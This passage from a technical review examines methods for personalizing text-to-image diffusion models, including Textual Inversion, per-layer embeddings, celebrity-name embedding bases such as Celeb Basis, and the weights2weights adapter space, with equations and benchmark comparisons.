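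Other comparisons found that Textual Inversion reproduces a subject's likeness much less well than DreamBooth. Ruiz and colleagues found this with both DINO and human raters. The raters also judged that DreamBooth's pictures fit the prompt better 81 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for Textual Inversion. *DreamBench++* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested seven methods on 150 reference images with nine prompts each. People scored Textual Inversion lowest on resemblance, at 0.316 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.453 for DreamBooth on the same base model.

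The figure of 0.827 is therefore weak evidence that one embedding captures a subject in detail. Gal and colleagues say that their method struggles with precise shapes and tends to capture the "semantic" essence instead. In all three comparisons, the method follows prompts less well than DreamBooth.

### Why the learned word drowns out the rest of the prompt

*Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) traces Textual Inversion's weak prompt following to the length of the learned vector. Ordinary token embeddings in CLIP have a length of about 0.4, while those learned by Textual Inversion often exceed 20.

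The text encoder adds a position vector $p$ to each token embedding and then passes the sum $x$ through a series of layers:

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + F_\ell\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Norm rescales its input to a standard size, so the vector $F_\ell$ adds has length at most $B_\ell$, however long $x$ is. If $x$ is longer than $B_\ell$, one layer can turn it by at most $\arcsin(B_\ell/\lVert x\rVert)$. For example, adding a vector of length 2 can turn a vector of length 4 by up to 30 degrees, but a vector of length 20 by less than 6. $p$ is also small next to such a long vector, so the encoder loses information about the word's position in the sentence.

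Measurements showed both effects. Layers turned the features of Textual Inversion words by 21 degrees on average, compared with 34 degrees for learned words whose embeddings had ordinary length. After the first normalization, a small classifier could identify any normal token's position perfectly but almost always failed on Textual Inversion words. The learned word therefore reaches the U-Net with little information from the surrounding prompt, such as "wearing a santa hat".

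Kim and colleagues' remedy, DTI, keeps the vector's length at the vocabulary's average and trains only its direction, with a slight pull towards the category word. The table compares DTI with ordinary Textual Inversion and with vectors that they shortened after training. Likeness is similarity under DINOv2, a successor to DINO, and prompt following is similarity under SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. The SANA model in the table is a diffusion transformer with 1.6 billion parameters.

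| Learned word | SDXL, likeness | SDXL, prompt | SANA, likeness | SANA, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 0.561 | 0.292 | 0.480 | 0.621 |
| The same, shortened after training | 0.243 | 0.466 | 0.253 | 0.655 |
| DTI | 0.450 | 0.522 | 0.479 | 0.744 |

Shortening the learned vector cuts likeness roughly in half, even though its direction stays the same. Kim and colleagues argue that meaning lies mainly in direction, and their evidence is good for ordinary words. The nearest neighbours of "apple" by direction, for example, are "apples", "fruit" and "peach". But the direction learned for a subject worked only at the length found in training. The vector's 768 numbers describe a dog only in combination with the particular frozen encoder and U-Net that process them.

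### A separate embedding for each layer

All the cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion normally receive the same text features. Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *P+*, gave different layers different prompts. When the layers that work on a coarse grid received "red cube" and those that work on a fine grid received "green lizard", the model drew a green cube. Swapping the prompts gave a red lizard. The object came from the coarse layers' prompt, and its colour came from the fine layers' prompt.

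Extended Textual Inversion keeps the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 frozen and learns one embedding for each of the model's 16 cross-attention layers, or 12,288 numbers in all. The text encoder processes the same sentence once with each embedding, producing a separate set of text features for each layer.

Training took 500 steps instead of 5,000, and about 15 minutes instead of 80. Raters preferred the results to those of ordinary Textual Inversion 76 per cent of the time for likeness and 73 per cent for fit to the prompt. The results may fit the prompt better partly because training was shorter, since ordinary Textual Inversion also followed prompts better when Voynov and colleagues stopped it at 500 steps. But its likeness fell, so shorter training does not explain the gain in likeness.

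A later test was less favourable to the per-layer method. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Kim and colleagues found that it had the lowest likeness score (0.273) and the highest prompt score (0.719) of four improved versions of Textual Inversion. Voynov and colleagues also concede that fine-tuning the model reproduces a subject more closely.

Per-layer embeddings make it possible to mix subjects. Sending a cat statue's embeddings to the coarse layers and a skull mug's to the rest produces an object with the statue's shape and the mug's surface. This shows which layers shape and colour information take effect in. It does not show that the model stores shape in some layers and colour in others, because the weights in those layers are the same for every subject.

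### When changing the input equals changing the weights

Let $c$ be the text feature of the new word and $W$ a key or value matrix in one layer. Changing the feature by $\delta$ gives the first output below, and changing the weights by $\Delta W$ gives the second:

$$W(c + \delta) = Wc + W\delta, \qquad (W + \Delta W)\,c = Wc + \Delta W c$$

The outputs are equal whenever $\Delta W c = W\delta$. The rest of the network receives only the output, so it produces the same image either way.

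For any change to the feature, a matching change to the weights exists. One choice is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\delta\,c^{\top}}{c^{\top}c}$$

Multiplying this by $c$ gives $W\delta$. It is a rank-one update, and it is Perfusion's basic edit with $C$ set to the identity matrix.

A small example shows both the match and its limits. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

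The original output is $(2, 1)$, and either change turns it into $(3, 1)$. If another word has the feature $(1, 0)$, changing $c$ leaves that word's output at $(2, 0)$, but the new weights move it to $(2.5, 0)$. Weight edits can therefore cause language drift where a new embedding cannot.

Going from weights to features is harder, because keys and values share one input. A single $\delta$ has to satisfy

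$$\begin{pmatrix} W_K \\ W_V \end{pmatrix}\delta = \begin{pmatrix} \Delta W_K \\ \Delta W_V \end{pmatrix}c$$

In Stable Diffusion v1, five cross-attention layers have key and value vectors of length 320, five of length 640 and six of length 1,280. To reproduce a weight edit in one layer, an edit to a token's 768-number text feature must produce the same key and value. In each of the narrowest layers, this gives 640 equations in 768 unknowns, which generally have a solution. Each middle layer gives 1,280 equations and each of the widest gives 2,560, so a feature edit usually can't exactly reproduce an arbitrary weight edit in those layers.

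One shared feature must also work for every layer at once, whereas weight edits can differ freely from layer to layer. Sharing the feature gives 24,960 equations for the same 768 unknowns. Using a separate feature for each layer raises the number of unknowns to 12,288, which is still too few for an exact match in general. The problem is easier in practice than these counts imply, because a good likeness does not require every key and value to match. Textual Inversion is further restricted because it sets the token embedding, so it can reach only features that the frozen text encoder produces from some embedding.

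The boundary between input and weights becomes harder still to draw when a method adapts all the text features. *TextBoost* (2024) describes a version in which each cross-attention layer receives its own adapted features while the key and value matrices stay unchanged. If such an adapter is a matrix $A$, then

$$W(Ac) = (WA)\,c$$

for every word in every prompt. The left side describes a frozen layer with a new input, and the right side a retrained layer with the old input. Both describe the same computation.

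A subject can therefore be described as stored in the input or in the weights, and Custom Diffusion's success in training key and value matrices does not conflict with Textual Inversion's success in training an embedding.

### Predicting the embedding from one photograph

Textual Inversion still runs an optimizer for every subject. An encoder-based method instead trains a separate network once, on many subjects, to turn a photograph into something the generator can use. *Zero-Shot Personalization of Objects via Textual Inversion* (Roy, Suin and Chellappa, 2026) trains such a network to predict a word embedding.

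The researchers first ran ordinary Textual Inversion on every image in a training set of 71 object categories. They then trained a three-layer network to predict each resulting embedding from CLIP's features for the image and a short sentence. Training was unstable until they had the network predict only the difference from the embedding of a common word such as "object". Finally, they fine-tuned the generator's cross-attention layers to work with the predicted embeddings. This changed some of the generator's original weights, but all of its weights stay fixed when a new subject arrives.

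Learning a new subject takes 2 seconds, compared with 2,400 for Textual Inversion. On the DreamBooth subjects, the method scored 0.670 on DINO, about the same as DreamBooth's 0.668, and 0.280 on CLIP-T, below DreamBooth's 0.305. It did much worse on 30 categories held out from the training collection, scoring 0.625 on image alignment, while DreamBooth and Textual Inversion both scored 0.752. One possible reason is that the DreamBooth subjects, largely pets, toys and household objects, may have resembled the training categories more closely. In one failure, the prompt was for the cat with a blue house behind it, and the model drew only the house.

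IP-Adapter, another encoder-based method, passes image features to the generator through added layers instead of compressing them into one word. *DreamBench++* reports a human-rated resemblance score of 0.570 for the standard SDXL version, almost the same as the 0.571 for a DreamBooth LoRA on the same model. The more detailed "Plus" version scored 0.755, the highest of the seven methods, but it scored lowest for following prompts, which suggests that it copied some of the reference image along with the subject.

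### Copying a subject from an image in the context

A diffusion transformer can reproduce a subject from a photograph without being trained to do so. In *Flux Already Knows*, Kang, Fotiadis and colleagues (2025) gave an unmodified FLUX.1 model a 3 × 3 grid with eight copies of the subject's photograph and a blank panel at the top left for it to fill in. The prompt described the grid as a set of pictures of one object and specified what the first should show.

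At every denoising step, the program resets the eight reference panels to the photograph with the right amount of noise and lets the model change only the blank one. Let $L$ be the compressed grid, $\epsilon$ the noise, $t$ the current noise level and $m$ a mask that is 1 in the blank panel and 0 elsewhere. The model receives

$$\hat{x}_t = m \odot x_t + (1 - m) \odot \big[(1-t)L + t\epsilon\big]$$

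Image tokens in FLUX attend to one another, so the subject's details can pass from the other eight panels to the blank one. Kang and colleagues strengthened this link by adding attention scores computed at coarser scales. They also had GPT-4o write detailed prompts from the photograph.

Adding these parts one at a time produced the following scores on the 30 DreamBooth subjects, out of 100:

| Set-up | DINO | CLIP-T |
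|---|---|---|
| One copy of the photograph | 42.6 | 30.8 |
| Three copies | 47.0 | 30.9 |
| Eight copies | 54.1 | 29.0 |
| Eight copies, background removed | 59.0 | 30.7 |
| With coarser-scale attention added | 60.2 | 31.0 |
| With detailed prompts added | 66.5 | 30.6 |

In the main test, which used four random seeds instead of one, the full method scored 64.0 on DINO. OminiControl, which adds 15 million trained parameters to FLUX, scored 62.7, and a method with a trained 2-billion-parameter add-on scored 66.6. Both of these methods followed prompts slightly better than the full method did.

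Some of the benchmark's photographs come from a public website, so FLUX may have seen them during pretraining. Such exposure cannot fully explain the likeness, which rose by more than 11 points when the same photograph appeared eight times instead of once. The detailed prompts added another 6 points, so some of the information about the subject's appearance came from the text.

Editing models such as FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 also take the subject from a photograph in their context, but their developers trained them to do this. Zheng and colleagues trained a FLUX-based model to copy subjects, and it scored 70.3 on DINO in their own tests, so training seems to improve on the plain model's existing ability.

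These methods show that frozen weights can contain a general ability to draw a kind of subject, while the input supplies the details of a particular one. Sometimes the input also makes use of specific information already in the weights, as when an embedding combines celebrity names or recovers a memorized training image. If the model has never seen a particular dog, the details of that dog have to come from the photographs.

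### What unusual subjects show about the limit

This general ability may not extend to unusual subjects, and a model may have to change its weights to learn those. Kang and colleagues found that quality fell for less common subjects with complicated structures. In *DreamBench++*, GPT-4o rated Textual Inversion's resemblance to the subject at 0.502 for animals but only 0.305 for objects, which vary more within a category. There must be some limit, since a model trained only on furniture would probably have no embedding that makes it draw a corgi.

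But a poor result with one kind of input does not show the limit of what a frozen model can do. FLUX scored 42.6 in one setup and 66.5 in another with the same weights. The setups differed in how much information reached the blank panel and how strongly the panel attended to it. Likewise, a failed run of Textual Inversion may mean that no suitable embedding exists, or only that the optimizer did not find one.

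Unusual subjects are also harder for methods that change the weights. Ruiz and colleagues found that DreamBooth sometimes produced fewer variations of rarer subjects. In *DreamBench++*, DreamBooth's resemblance score likewise fell from 0.640 on animals to 0.488 on objects. On people, it scored 0.199, below Textual Inversion's 0.358.

Better evidence for the reply comes from adding a small weight update to a learned word. Kim and colleagues trained a DTI embedding together with a rank-4 LoRA, using a different training objective. Likeness was 0.568, compared with 0.450 for the embedding alone on SDXL, and the prompt score was 0.635, compared with 0.522. Both scores rose, so likeness did not improve simply by weakening prompt following. The weight update seems to have added something that a single embedding lacked, although separate embeddings for each layer or a reference photograph might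 have added it too.

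## New faces as combinations of celebrity-name embeddings

Stable Diffusion can draw many celebrities from their names alone, in new scenes and next to other people. In *Inserting Anybody in Diffusion Models via Celeb Basis*, Yuan, Cun and colleagues (2023) used this ability to add people the model had never seen. Their method, Celeb Basis, represents a new face as a combination of celebrities' name embeddings. Like Textual Inversion, it leaves all of the model's weights frozen.

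*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites Celeb Basis and a later method, MagicNaming, for a stronger claim, that celebrity identities span a subspace of the text embeddings. A subspace is a flat region with fewer dimensions than the full space. If faces had their own subspace, the model would contain a compact coordinate system for people.

### From 1,500 names to 1,024 numbers

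Yuan and colleagues began by blending names. They picked two celebrities at random, with embeddings $v_1$ and $v_2$, and gave the model a mixture:

$$\hat{v} = \lambda v_1 + (1-\lambda)\,v_2, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

The model still drew a human face, and the new person could act in a scene or appear with other celebrities. This suggested that other combinations of names might produce any face one wanted.

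"Inserting Anybody in Diffusion Models via Celeb Basis" collected about 1,500 names from Wikipedia and had Stable Diffusion draw each person in a plain photo, playing the guitar, and talking with Barack Obama. It kept the 691 names that gave a consistent, recognizable person. The rejected names included Rowan Atkinson, whose face the model confused with Obama's, and Stephen Chow, whose pictures looked little like him.

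They then kept the first two token embeddings of each name, which correspond only roughly to a first name and a surname because the tokenizer splits unfamiliar names. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *StableIdentity*, later found that only 56 per cent of the two-word names on this list consist of exactly two tokens. "Deschanel" is split into three tokens, so Celeb Basis keeps at most the first.

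The first-name and surname embeddings form two separate sets. After removing duplicates from each set, Yuan and colleagues computed its mean and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most. A new person's two embeddings are

$$\hat{v}_k = \bar{C}_k + \sum_{x=1}^{512} \alpha_k^x\, b_k^x, \qquad k = 1, 2$$

where $\bar{C}_k$ is the mean of set $k$, $b_k^x$ is its $x$th component and $\alpha_k^x$ is the weight on that component. The mean alone already produces a face. With 512 weights for each of two tokens, a person takes up 1,024 numbers, or about 2 kilobytes.

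The 1,024 weights come from a single photograph. ArcFace, a face-recognition network, turns the photograph into a vector of 512 numbers, and one trained layer turns that vector into the weights and normalizes their length. Training uses the ordinary diffusion loss and takes about three minutes. It adjusts the layer's $512 \times 1{,}024$ parameters, or about half a million, but the user stores only the 1,024 weights afterwards.

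### Likeness depends on who measures it

Yuan and colleagues compared the methods on synthetic faces, using one picture of each face. In the table, likeness is similarity measured with a face-recognition network, and prompt following is similarity measured with CLIP. The last two columns are average ratings from 100 people on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Numbers trained or stored | Likeness | Prompt following | Pictures with a detectable face | Rated likeness | Rated prompt following |
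|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 1,536 | 0.296 | 0.164 | 93% | 2.55 | 1.88 |
| Celeb Basis | 1,024 | 0.207 | 0.255 | 85% | 3.37 | 4.01 |
| Custom Diffusion | 57 million | 0.139 | 0.261 | 80% | 2.96 | 3.55 |
| DreamBooth | 983 million | 0.051 | 0.200 | 55% | 2.75 | 3.70 |

Textual Inversion has the highest measured likeness but the lowest rated likeness and prompt following, which again suggests copying. Celeb Basis offers the best compromise here, but the likeness score may favour it because ArcFace supplies both the method's input and the score.

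The Celeb Basis scores also come from a model trained on ten faces at once. When Yuan and colleagues trained it on one face at a time, it scored 0.219 for likeness and 0.223 for prompt following, where Custom Diffusion scored well above it at 0.261.

A later comparison by Wang, Jia and colleagues ranked the methods differently. It used 70 photographs of people who were not celebrities and scored face similarity out of 100. Celeb Basis scored 25.6, below Textual Inversion at 31.3 and DreamBooth at 35.8, and it followed prompts slightly less well than either. Different Stable Diffusion versions may partly explain the change. Still, DreamBooth's 0.051 in the first comparison looks like a failure of that set-up, which used a single training picture, rather than a limit of the method.

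### What happens without the basis

Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, starting from the version trained on one face.

| Version | Likeness | Prompt following | Pictures with a detectable face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 691 names, 512 components | 0.219 | 0.223 | 81% |
| 64 components | 0.106 | 0.225 | 76% |
| 256 components | 0.066 | 0.181 | 60% |
| 768 components | 0.084 | 0.138 | 47% |
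| 350 names | 0.202 | 0.221 | 69% |
| Names not filtered | 0.204 | 0.194 | 81% |
| No basis | 0.253 | 0.139 | 69% |

Removing the basis of celebrity-name embeddings raised measured likeness but cut prompt following by more than a third, so the basis helps the new person fit into scenes. Some of the extra likeness may be copying, as with Textual Inversion. But if the celebrity directions made the face accurate, removing them should have lowered likeness.

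Filtering the names also mainly improved prompt following. The unfiltered list includes people the model draws badly or has trouble placing in scenes, and using it lowered the prompt-following score from 0.223 to 0.194 while likeness hardly changed.

The results for the number of components are harder to explain. Likeness fell between 64 and 256 components, rose sharply at 512 and fell again at 768. Yet the first 256 components can produce every embedding that the first 64 can, with the other weights set to zero. The lower score at 256 must therefore come from training, not from a lack of suitable embeddings.

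The test with 350 names supports the same conclusion. After subtracting their mean, 350 embeddings span at most 349 directions, yet likeness was 0.202, about three times the score with 256 components. The full set of 691 names spans at most 690 directions, so the run with 768 components does not use a larger basis. Yuan and colleagues explain that this setting skips principal component analysis. That leaves the embedding as unrestricted as in the "no basis" run, but likeness was only a third as high. The scores vary too much for the table to show how many dimensions faces need.

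### Testing for an identity subspace

Keeping 512 of 768 dimensions is a mild restriction. If the 512 directions were completely random, they would still capture on average two-thirds of the squared length of any vector:

$$\frac{512}{768} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{2}{3}} \approx 0.82$$

The subspace would therefore contain a vector close to an arbitrary embedding, with a cosine similarity of about 0.82. With 64 random directions, the similarity would be only about 0.29. A good result with 64 components would thus have been much stronger evidence for an identity subspace, but likeness was half that of the standard version.

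Being able to write a new face as a combination of names also means little, because any 768 linearly independent embeddings can be combined to give any vector in the space exactly, even if they all belong to words unrelated to faces. The informative control is a basis built in the same way from 691 random words, ideally with the celebrities' mean left in place. If it worked equally well, the celebrity directions would have nothing special to do with identity. Yuan and colleagues' ablations do not include this control. *Efficient Personalized Text-to-image Generation by Leveraging Textual Subspace* (2024) comes closest with BaTex, a method that learns a subject as a combination of related ordinary vocabulary embeddings. BaTex shows that the approach can be used without celebrities, but it is not a random control because its words are chosen for their relevance.

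StableIdentity comes closer to separating the explanations, because it uses celebrity names but no subspace. Wang, Jia and colleagues kept the 326 names that consist of exactly two tokens and recorded only the mean $\mu(C)$ and the standard deviation $\sigma(C)$ of each dimension. Their network predicts a vector $v'$ from a photograph and then shifts and stretches it to match:

$$v^* = \sigma(C)\,\frac{v' - \mu(v')}{\sigma(v')} + \mu(C)$$

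In the fraction, $\mu(v')$ and $\sigma(v')$ are the mean and standard deviation across the entries of $v'$. Fixing them removes two degrees of freedom from the embedding, which has 1,024 entries in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model used in the experiments. The resulting embedding can otherwise point in any direction, but its entries have about the same mean and spread as those of a celebrity's name.

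When the researchers left this step out, face similarity rose from 37.1 to 47.8 and the prompt score fell from 29.0 to 24.8. Yuan and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they removed their basis. Much of Celeb Basis's gain could therefore come from starting at the average name embedding and keeping the vector at a normal size, and the choice of directions may matter less.

The sizes of the learned values fit this explanation. Entries in celebrity embeddings ranged from −0.056 to 0.055, compared with −0.052 to 0.056 for StableIdentity, −0.150 to 0.159 for Celeb Basis and −0.904 to 0.761 for Textual Inversion. Kim and colleagues also improved prompt following by controlling a vector's length, without using celebrity names.

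### A name-like embedding need not belong to anyone

*MagicNaming* looks for a "name space" in which every point corresponds to a specific person. *CharacterFactory* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) provides a test of this idea, though its method was designed to invent characters. A small generator network turns 64 random numbers into two token embeddings. A second network is trained to distinguish these from the embeddings of 326 real celebrity names, and the generator is trained until its output is hard to tell apart from them.

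With this objective alone, the embeddings produced pictures of people that matched the prompts, but the face changed whenever the prompt did. The similarity between a plain photo of the character and pictures of the character in other scenes was only 0.078. The researchers then penalized differences between the text features that the same pair of embeddings produces in different sentences, which raised the similarity to 0.498.

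So an embedding can resemble a celebrity's name closely enough to work as a person in a prompt without specifying one particular person. The generator may have learned the distribution of names imperfectly from only 326 examples, but real names behave this way too. When Alper and colleagues slightly altered celebrity names, changing "Jodie Foster" to "Jolie Fuster", the models drew plausible strangers who varied more from picture to picture. They suggest that the models build such faces from what a name implies about traits such as gender and ethnicity.

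The embedding space around a known name is more orderly. In *CharacterFactory*, small random changes to a celebrity's embedding left the identity intact, and gradual changes to the generator's 64 input numbers changed the face gradually. Together with Yuan and colleagues' blends, these results are good evidence of smooth paths between faces, but they do not establish that the faces fill a flat subspace or that every point in that subspace corresponds to a person.

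### Working after the text encoder

The methods described so far produce token embeddings. In *MagicNaming*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) instead predict text features for SDXL. They had noticed that moving the text features of a celebrity's name into another prompt made the celebrity appear in the new scene.

They collected names from the captions of LAION-5B, a large public set of images, and used SDXL to generate four portraits for each name. They kept a name only if a face-recognition program classified all four portraits as the same person, and kept only real photographs that matched the portraits. This left 42,000 people and about 810,000 photographs. They then trained a network to predict the first eight text features of a person's name from a photograph. The network needs no further training for each new face.

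At generation time, the program inserts the predicted features, eight vectors of 2,048 numbers each, between the prompt's start marker and its first word. The text encoder has already processed the rest of the prompt without the name, so all the information about the new face comes from these vectors.

The raw prediction $F$ needs two corrections. With $\bar{F}$ for the average of the 42,000 names,

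$$F' = \bar{F} + 5\,(F - \bar{F}), \qquad F'' = 80\,\frac{F'}{\lVert F' \rVert}$$

The first step exaggerates the difference from the average name fivefold, and the second sets the vector's length. The first is probably needed because the network trains on squared error, which favours guesses near the average when the answer is uncertain. The answer is uncertain here because a photograph doesn't show how a person's name is spelled.

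Zhao and colleagues report a consistency score of 0.562 for MagicNaming, against 0.547 for PhotoMaker, a competing face method. They describe comparing each of 1,000 pictures with a random one of the other 999, only 49 of which show the same person, so the score is hard to interpret. Similarity to the original photographs is a more useful measure. It rose from 0.401 with SDXL frozen to 0.500 when they also trained a LoRA on the image network, so the predicted name evidently did not capture the whole likeness. Adding the LoRA also lowered the prompt score from 43.5 to 37.5.

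More recent methods use names alongside other inputs. *ID-EA* (2025) refines the output of a face-recognition network, using 691 well-known names as an anchor in text space. *Training for Identity, Inference for Controllability* (Pang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) predicts three text features that stand for a full name in SDXL, and also passes facial features to the image network through added cross-attention layers.

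The predicted features were about four times as long as those of ordinary names. Rescaling them to the average length of several hundred common names raised the prompt score from 21.2 to 30.7. On 100 non-celebrity faces, likeness was 0.191 with the name features alone, 0.228 with the added layers alone and 0.469 with both. Pang and colleagues tuned the strength of the two parts for use together, so 0.191 is not the highest likeness that three text features can reach. Even so, a name-like input seems to work best here as a supplement to the added layers, which are a more direct route.

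### Faces unlike the celebrities

All of these methods rely on a selected group of people. Yuan and colleagues kept names that Stable Diffusion draws reliably, which favours famous people. StableIdentity and *CharacterFactory* also required each part of the name to be a single token, which probably favours names common in English text. The resulting 326 names belong to 226 men and 100 women.

Alper and colleagues measured how much a person's fame affects how well a model can draw them. They took 1,269 people from English Wikipedia, from the very famous to the obscure, and compared the faces that SDXL and FLUX.1 drew from their names with real photographs. Page views correlated with likeness at 0.36 to 0.53, depending on the model. For the least famous tenth, a classifier could hardly distinguish between pictures made with the real name and pictures made with an altered one.

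SDXL reproduced more identities than FLUX.1 did. For the actress Casey Wilson, similarity to her real face was above 0.37 in the SDXL models and below 0.07 in the FLUX models. The same filter would therefore leave fewer names for a FLUX.1 basis, and the approach may work less well for newer models.

It is still unclear whether these methods reproduce a new face less accurately when it looks unlike the celebrities. Celeb Basis and StableIdentity show sample pictures of people of several races but do not report scores by race. CharacterFactory's generator scored 0.477 for consistency when trained only on men's names and 0.451 when trained only on women's names, but the women's version had fewer than half as many names to learn from. The characters are also invented, so these scores do not measure likeness to a real person.

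Face-recognition scores may also hide the problem. Alper and colleagues asked people to judge SDXL's likenesses of 100 celebrities and compared their answers with the automatic score. The correlation was 0.74 for White celebrities, 0.44 for Black celebrities and 0.36 for Asian celebrities. A fair test of coverage would need human judges to rate likeness, and would check whether it falls as faces become less similar to their nearest celebrity.

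### What the coordinates record

Yuan and colleagues calculate their basis from the table of token embeddings, without using any images. The 1,024 weights then determine a pair of vectors that makes the frozen model draw a particular face.

The same vectors still determine who appears when the image network is altered, though the altered network changes how that person is drawn. Wang, Jia and colleagues put embeddings from StableIdentity into a video generator whose U-Net was fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the person appeared in the video. Zhao and colleagues put their predicted names into a version of SDXL specialized in one style, and it drew the people in that style.

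Some of the knowledge about faces is in the frozen text encoder. Many of CLIP's training captions named the people in the pictures. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026), a version of CLIP picked the right name for a face from 500 candidates up to 88.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent by chance. So the embedding of a celebrity's name can already contain information about appearance when it reaches the U-Net, and combining names may make use of that information.

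Coordinates in embedding space specify a face for a model that can already draw faces. Identity directions in the weights of fine-tuned models differ because moving along them changes the network itself.

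## What collections of personalized models have in common

In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues looked for identity directions in the weights. They fine-tuned about 65,000 copies of one model, each on a different set of face pictures, and compared the updates. The updates would have little in common if training gave every face its own arbitrary code. But if the updates for bearded people share a component, adding that component to a clean-shaven person's model should give that person a beard.

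### A space with one point per model

The faces come from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, such as baldness and eyeglasses. For each photograph, an image generator made ten pictures of a consistent-looking person. Dravid and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on each set using DreamBooth with a rank-one LoRA. The base model was Realistic Vision 5.1, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned for photographic portraits.

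The trained matrices of a LoRA, saved without the base model, make up an adapter. Each adapter here has 99,648 numbers. Written in one long row, they give a single point $\theta_i$. Dravid and colleagues applied principal component analysis to these points, as Yuan and colleagues had done with name embeddings, and obtained a set of directions $w_k$. Any model in the resulting space, called weights2weights, has the form

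$$\theta = \bar\theta + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \beta_k w_k$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average adapter and the coefficients $\beta_k$ are the model's coordinates. Dravid and colleagues kept 1,000 components for changing attributes and 10,000 for fitting a new photograph.

In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) counted 64,974 adapters for only 9,256 people in the released collection, with a median of six per person. CelebA often has several photographs of the same celebrity, and Dravid and colleagues treated each photograph as a separate identity because a person can look very different from one to the next.

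The two papers also differ on which layers the adapters change. Dravid and colleagues name the query and value matrices of cross-attention, while Grävinghoff and colleagues name those of both self-attention and cross-attention. The adapters' size supports the second account, since rank-one updates would have 49,728 numbers for cross-attention alone and 99,648 for both. About three-quarters of the numbers therefore belong to matrices that receive image features instead of text, and no key matrix changes.

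### New people, edited people and people from one photograph

To create a new person, the program samples each coefficient from a normal distribution with the mean and spread found among the existing adapters. The new models generated realistic people who stayed recognizable from picture to picture. When Dravid and colleagues compared each new person with the one from the closest existing adapter, they found some shared features, such as a jawline or eye shape, but no copies.

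To edit a person, they used the CelebA labels to fit a linear classifier that separates, for example, adapters for people with and without a beard. The direction $n$ at right angles to the boundary gives the edit:

$$\theta_{\text{edit}} = \theta + \alpha n$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes a stronger change. The edit produces a new model, so the beard appears in every picture of that person. The table compares these edits with naming the attribute in the prompt and with Concept Sliders, which are LoRAs trained to strengthen or weaken one attribute. Identity is a similarity score computed with a face-recognition network. LPIPS measures unwanted change as the visual difference between the pictures before and after the edit, and lower is better.

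| Edit | Identity: prompt | Identity: slider | Identity: weights2weights | Change: prompt | Change: slider | Change: weights2weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Chubby | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Narrow eyes | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

An edit that did nothing would score perfectly on both measures, so it also matters whether the intended change appeared. Weights2weights had the highest CLIP similarity to a description of the edit for gender and narrow eyes, and about the same as the sliders for "chubby". Twenty-five raters preferred its edits to the sliders' 71.6 per cent of the time. Dravid and colleagues tested the edits on 100 people whose adapters they had not used to find the directions, so the directions also work for new people.

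To fit a new person from one photograph, training adjusts only the 10,000 coefficients. On 100 portraits from another collection, the results were:

| Method | Pictures of the person | Numbers trained | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth with LoRA | Several | 99,648 | 0.69 |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | One | 99,648 | 0.43 |
| weights2weights | One | 10,000 | 0.64 |

The same score was 0.60 for Celeb Basis and 0.62 for a face version of IP-Adapter. The restriction helps because the other adapters came from varied pictures of each person, and the new model can differ from the average only in ways that those adapters did. The restriction also limits what the model can draw. A painted or cartoon face comes out as a realistic person with similar features, and Dravid and colleagues found that the space worked poorly for faces whose attributes were rare in the collection.

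### How many directions a face needs

The best number of components depended on the task. With only 100, the direction for "goatee" relied on cues such as skin colour, and with 10,000 it could also change eye colour or clothes. For reproducing a new face, 1,000 components were too few to give consistent results, and 20,000 led to overfitted, distorted portraits.

Describing a face in this space therefore takes thousands of coordinates, and the space is low-dimensional only compared with the full adapter. One adapter for each of the 9,256 people could not span ten thousand dimensions, so some of the components must describe differences between adapters for the same person. These differences could be a change of hairstyle, a feature of the generated pictures or chance variation in training.

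Grävinghoff and colleagues also found that the variation among the adapters is spread over many directions. They trained a network to compress about 5,700 of them. In the compressed versions, the first principal component accounted for 3.1 per cent of the variation, and the first 256 together accounted for 40.9 per cent.

They provided better evidence that the directions matter by adding random noise to the original adapters. When the noise was half the overall standard deviation of the adapters' numbers, people remained broadly recognizable. At three-quarters, most pictures no longer showed faces, and at the full standard deviation none did. But when they moved gradually from one person's adapter to another's, the model drew a plausible face all the way. If two adapters each lie one standard deviation from the average in unrelated directions, their midpoint is about $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.71$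 standard deviations from each. The model can therefore still draw a face after a move towards another person's adapter that is about as large as the random changes that usually destroy it.

The comparison somewhat favours the step towards another person, because a midpoint lies closer to the average adapter while random noise moves away from it. The noise was also equally strong in every layer, although some layers may normally vary much less than others. A stricter control would match the noise to each layer's usual variation. For fitting photographs, Dravid and colleagues' comparisons do not include the corresponding control, which would fit the same portraits using 10,000 random directions.

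### The same update can have different coordinates

Different pairs of LoRA matrices, $B$ and $A$, can have the same product. At rank one, the column $B = (2, 0)$ and the row $A = (3, 1)$ give the same update as $(-2, 0)$ and $(-3, -1)$. If the entries of each pair are listed as a single point, the two points are $(2, 0, 3, 1)$ and $(-2, 0, -3, -1)$. Their midpoint is zero, which corresponds to no update.

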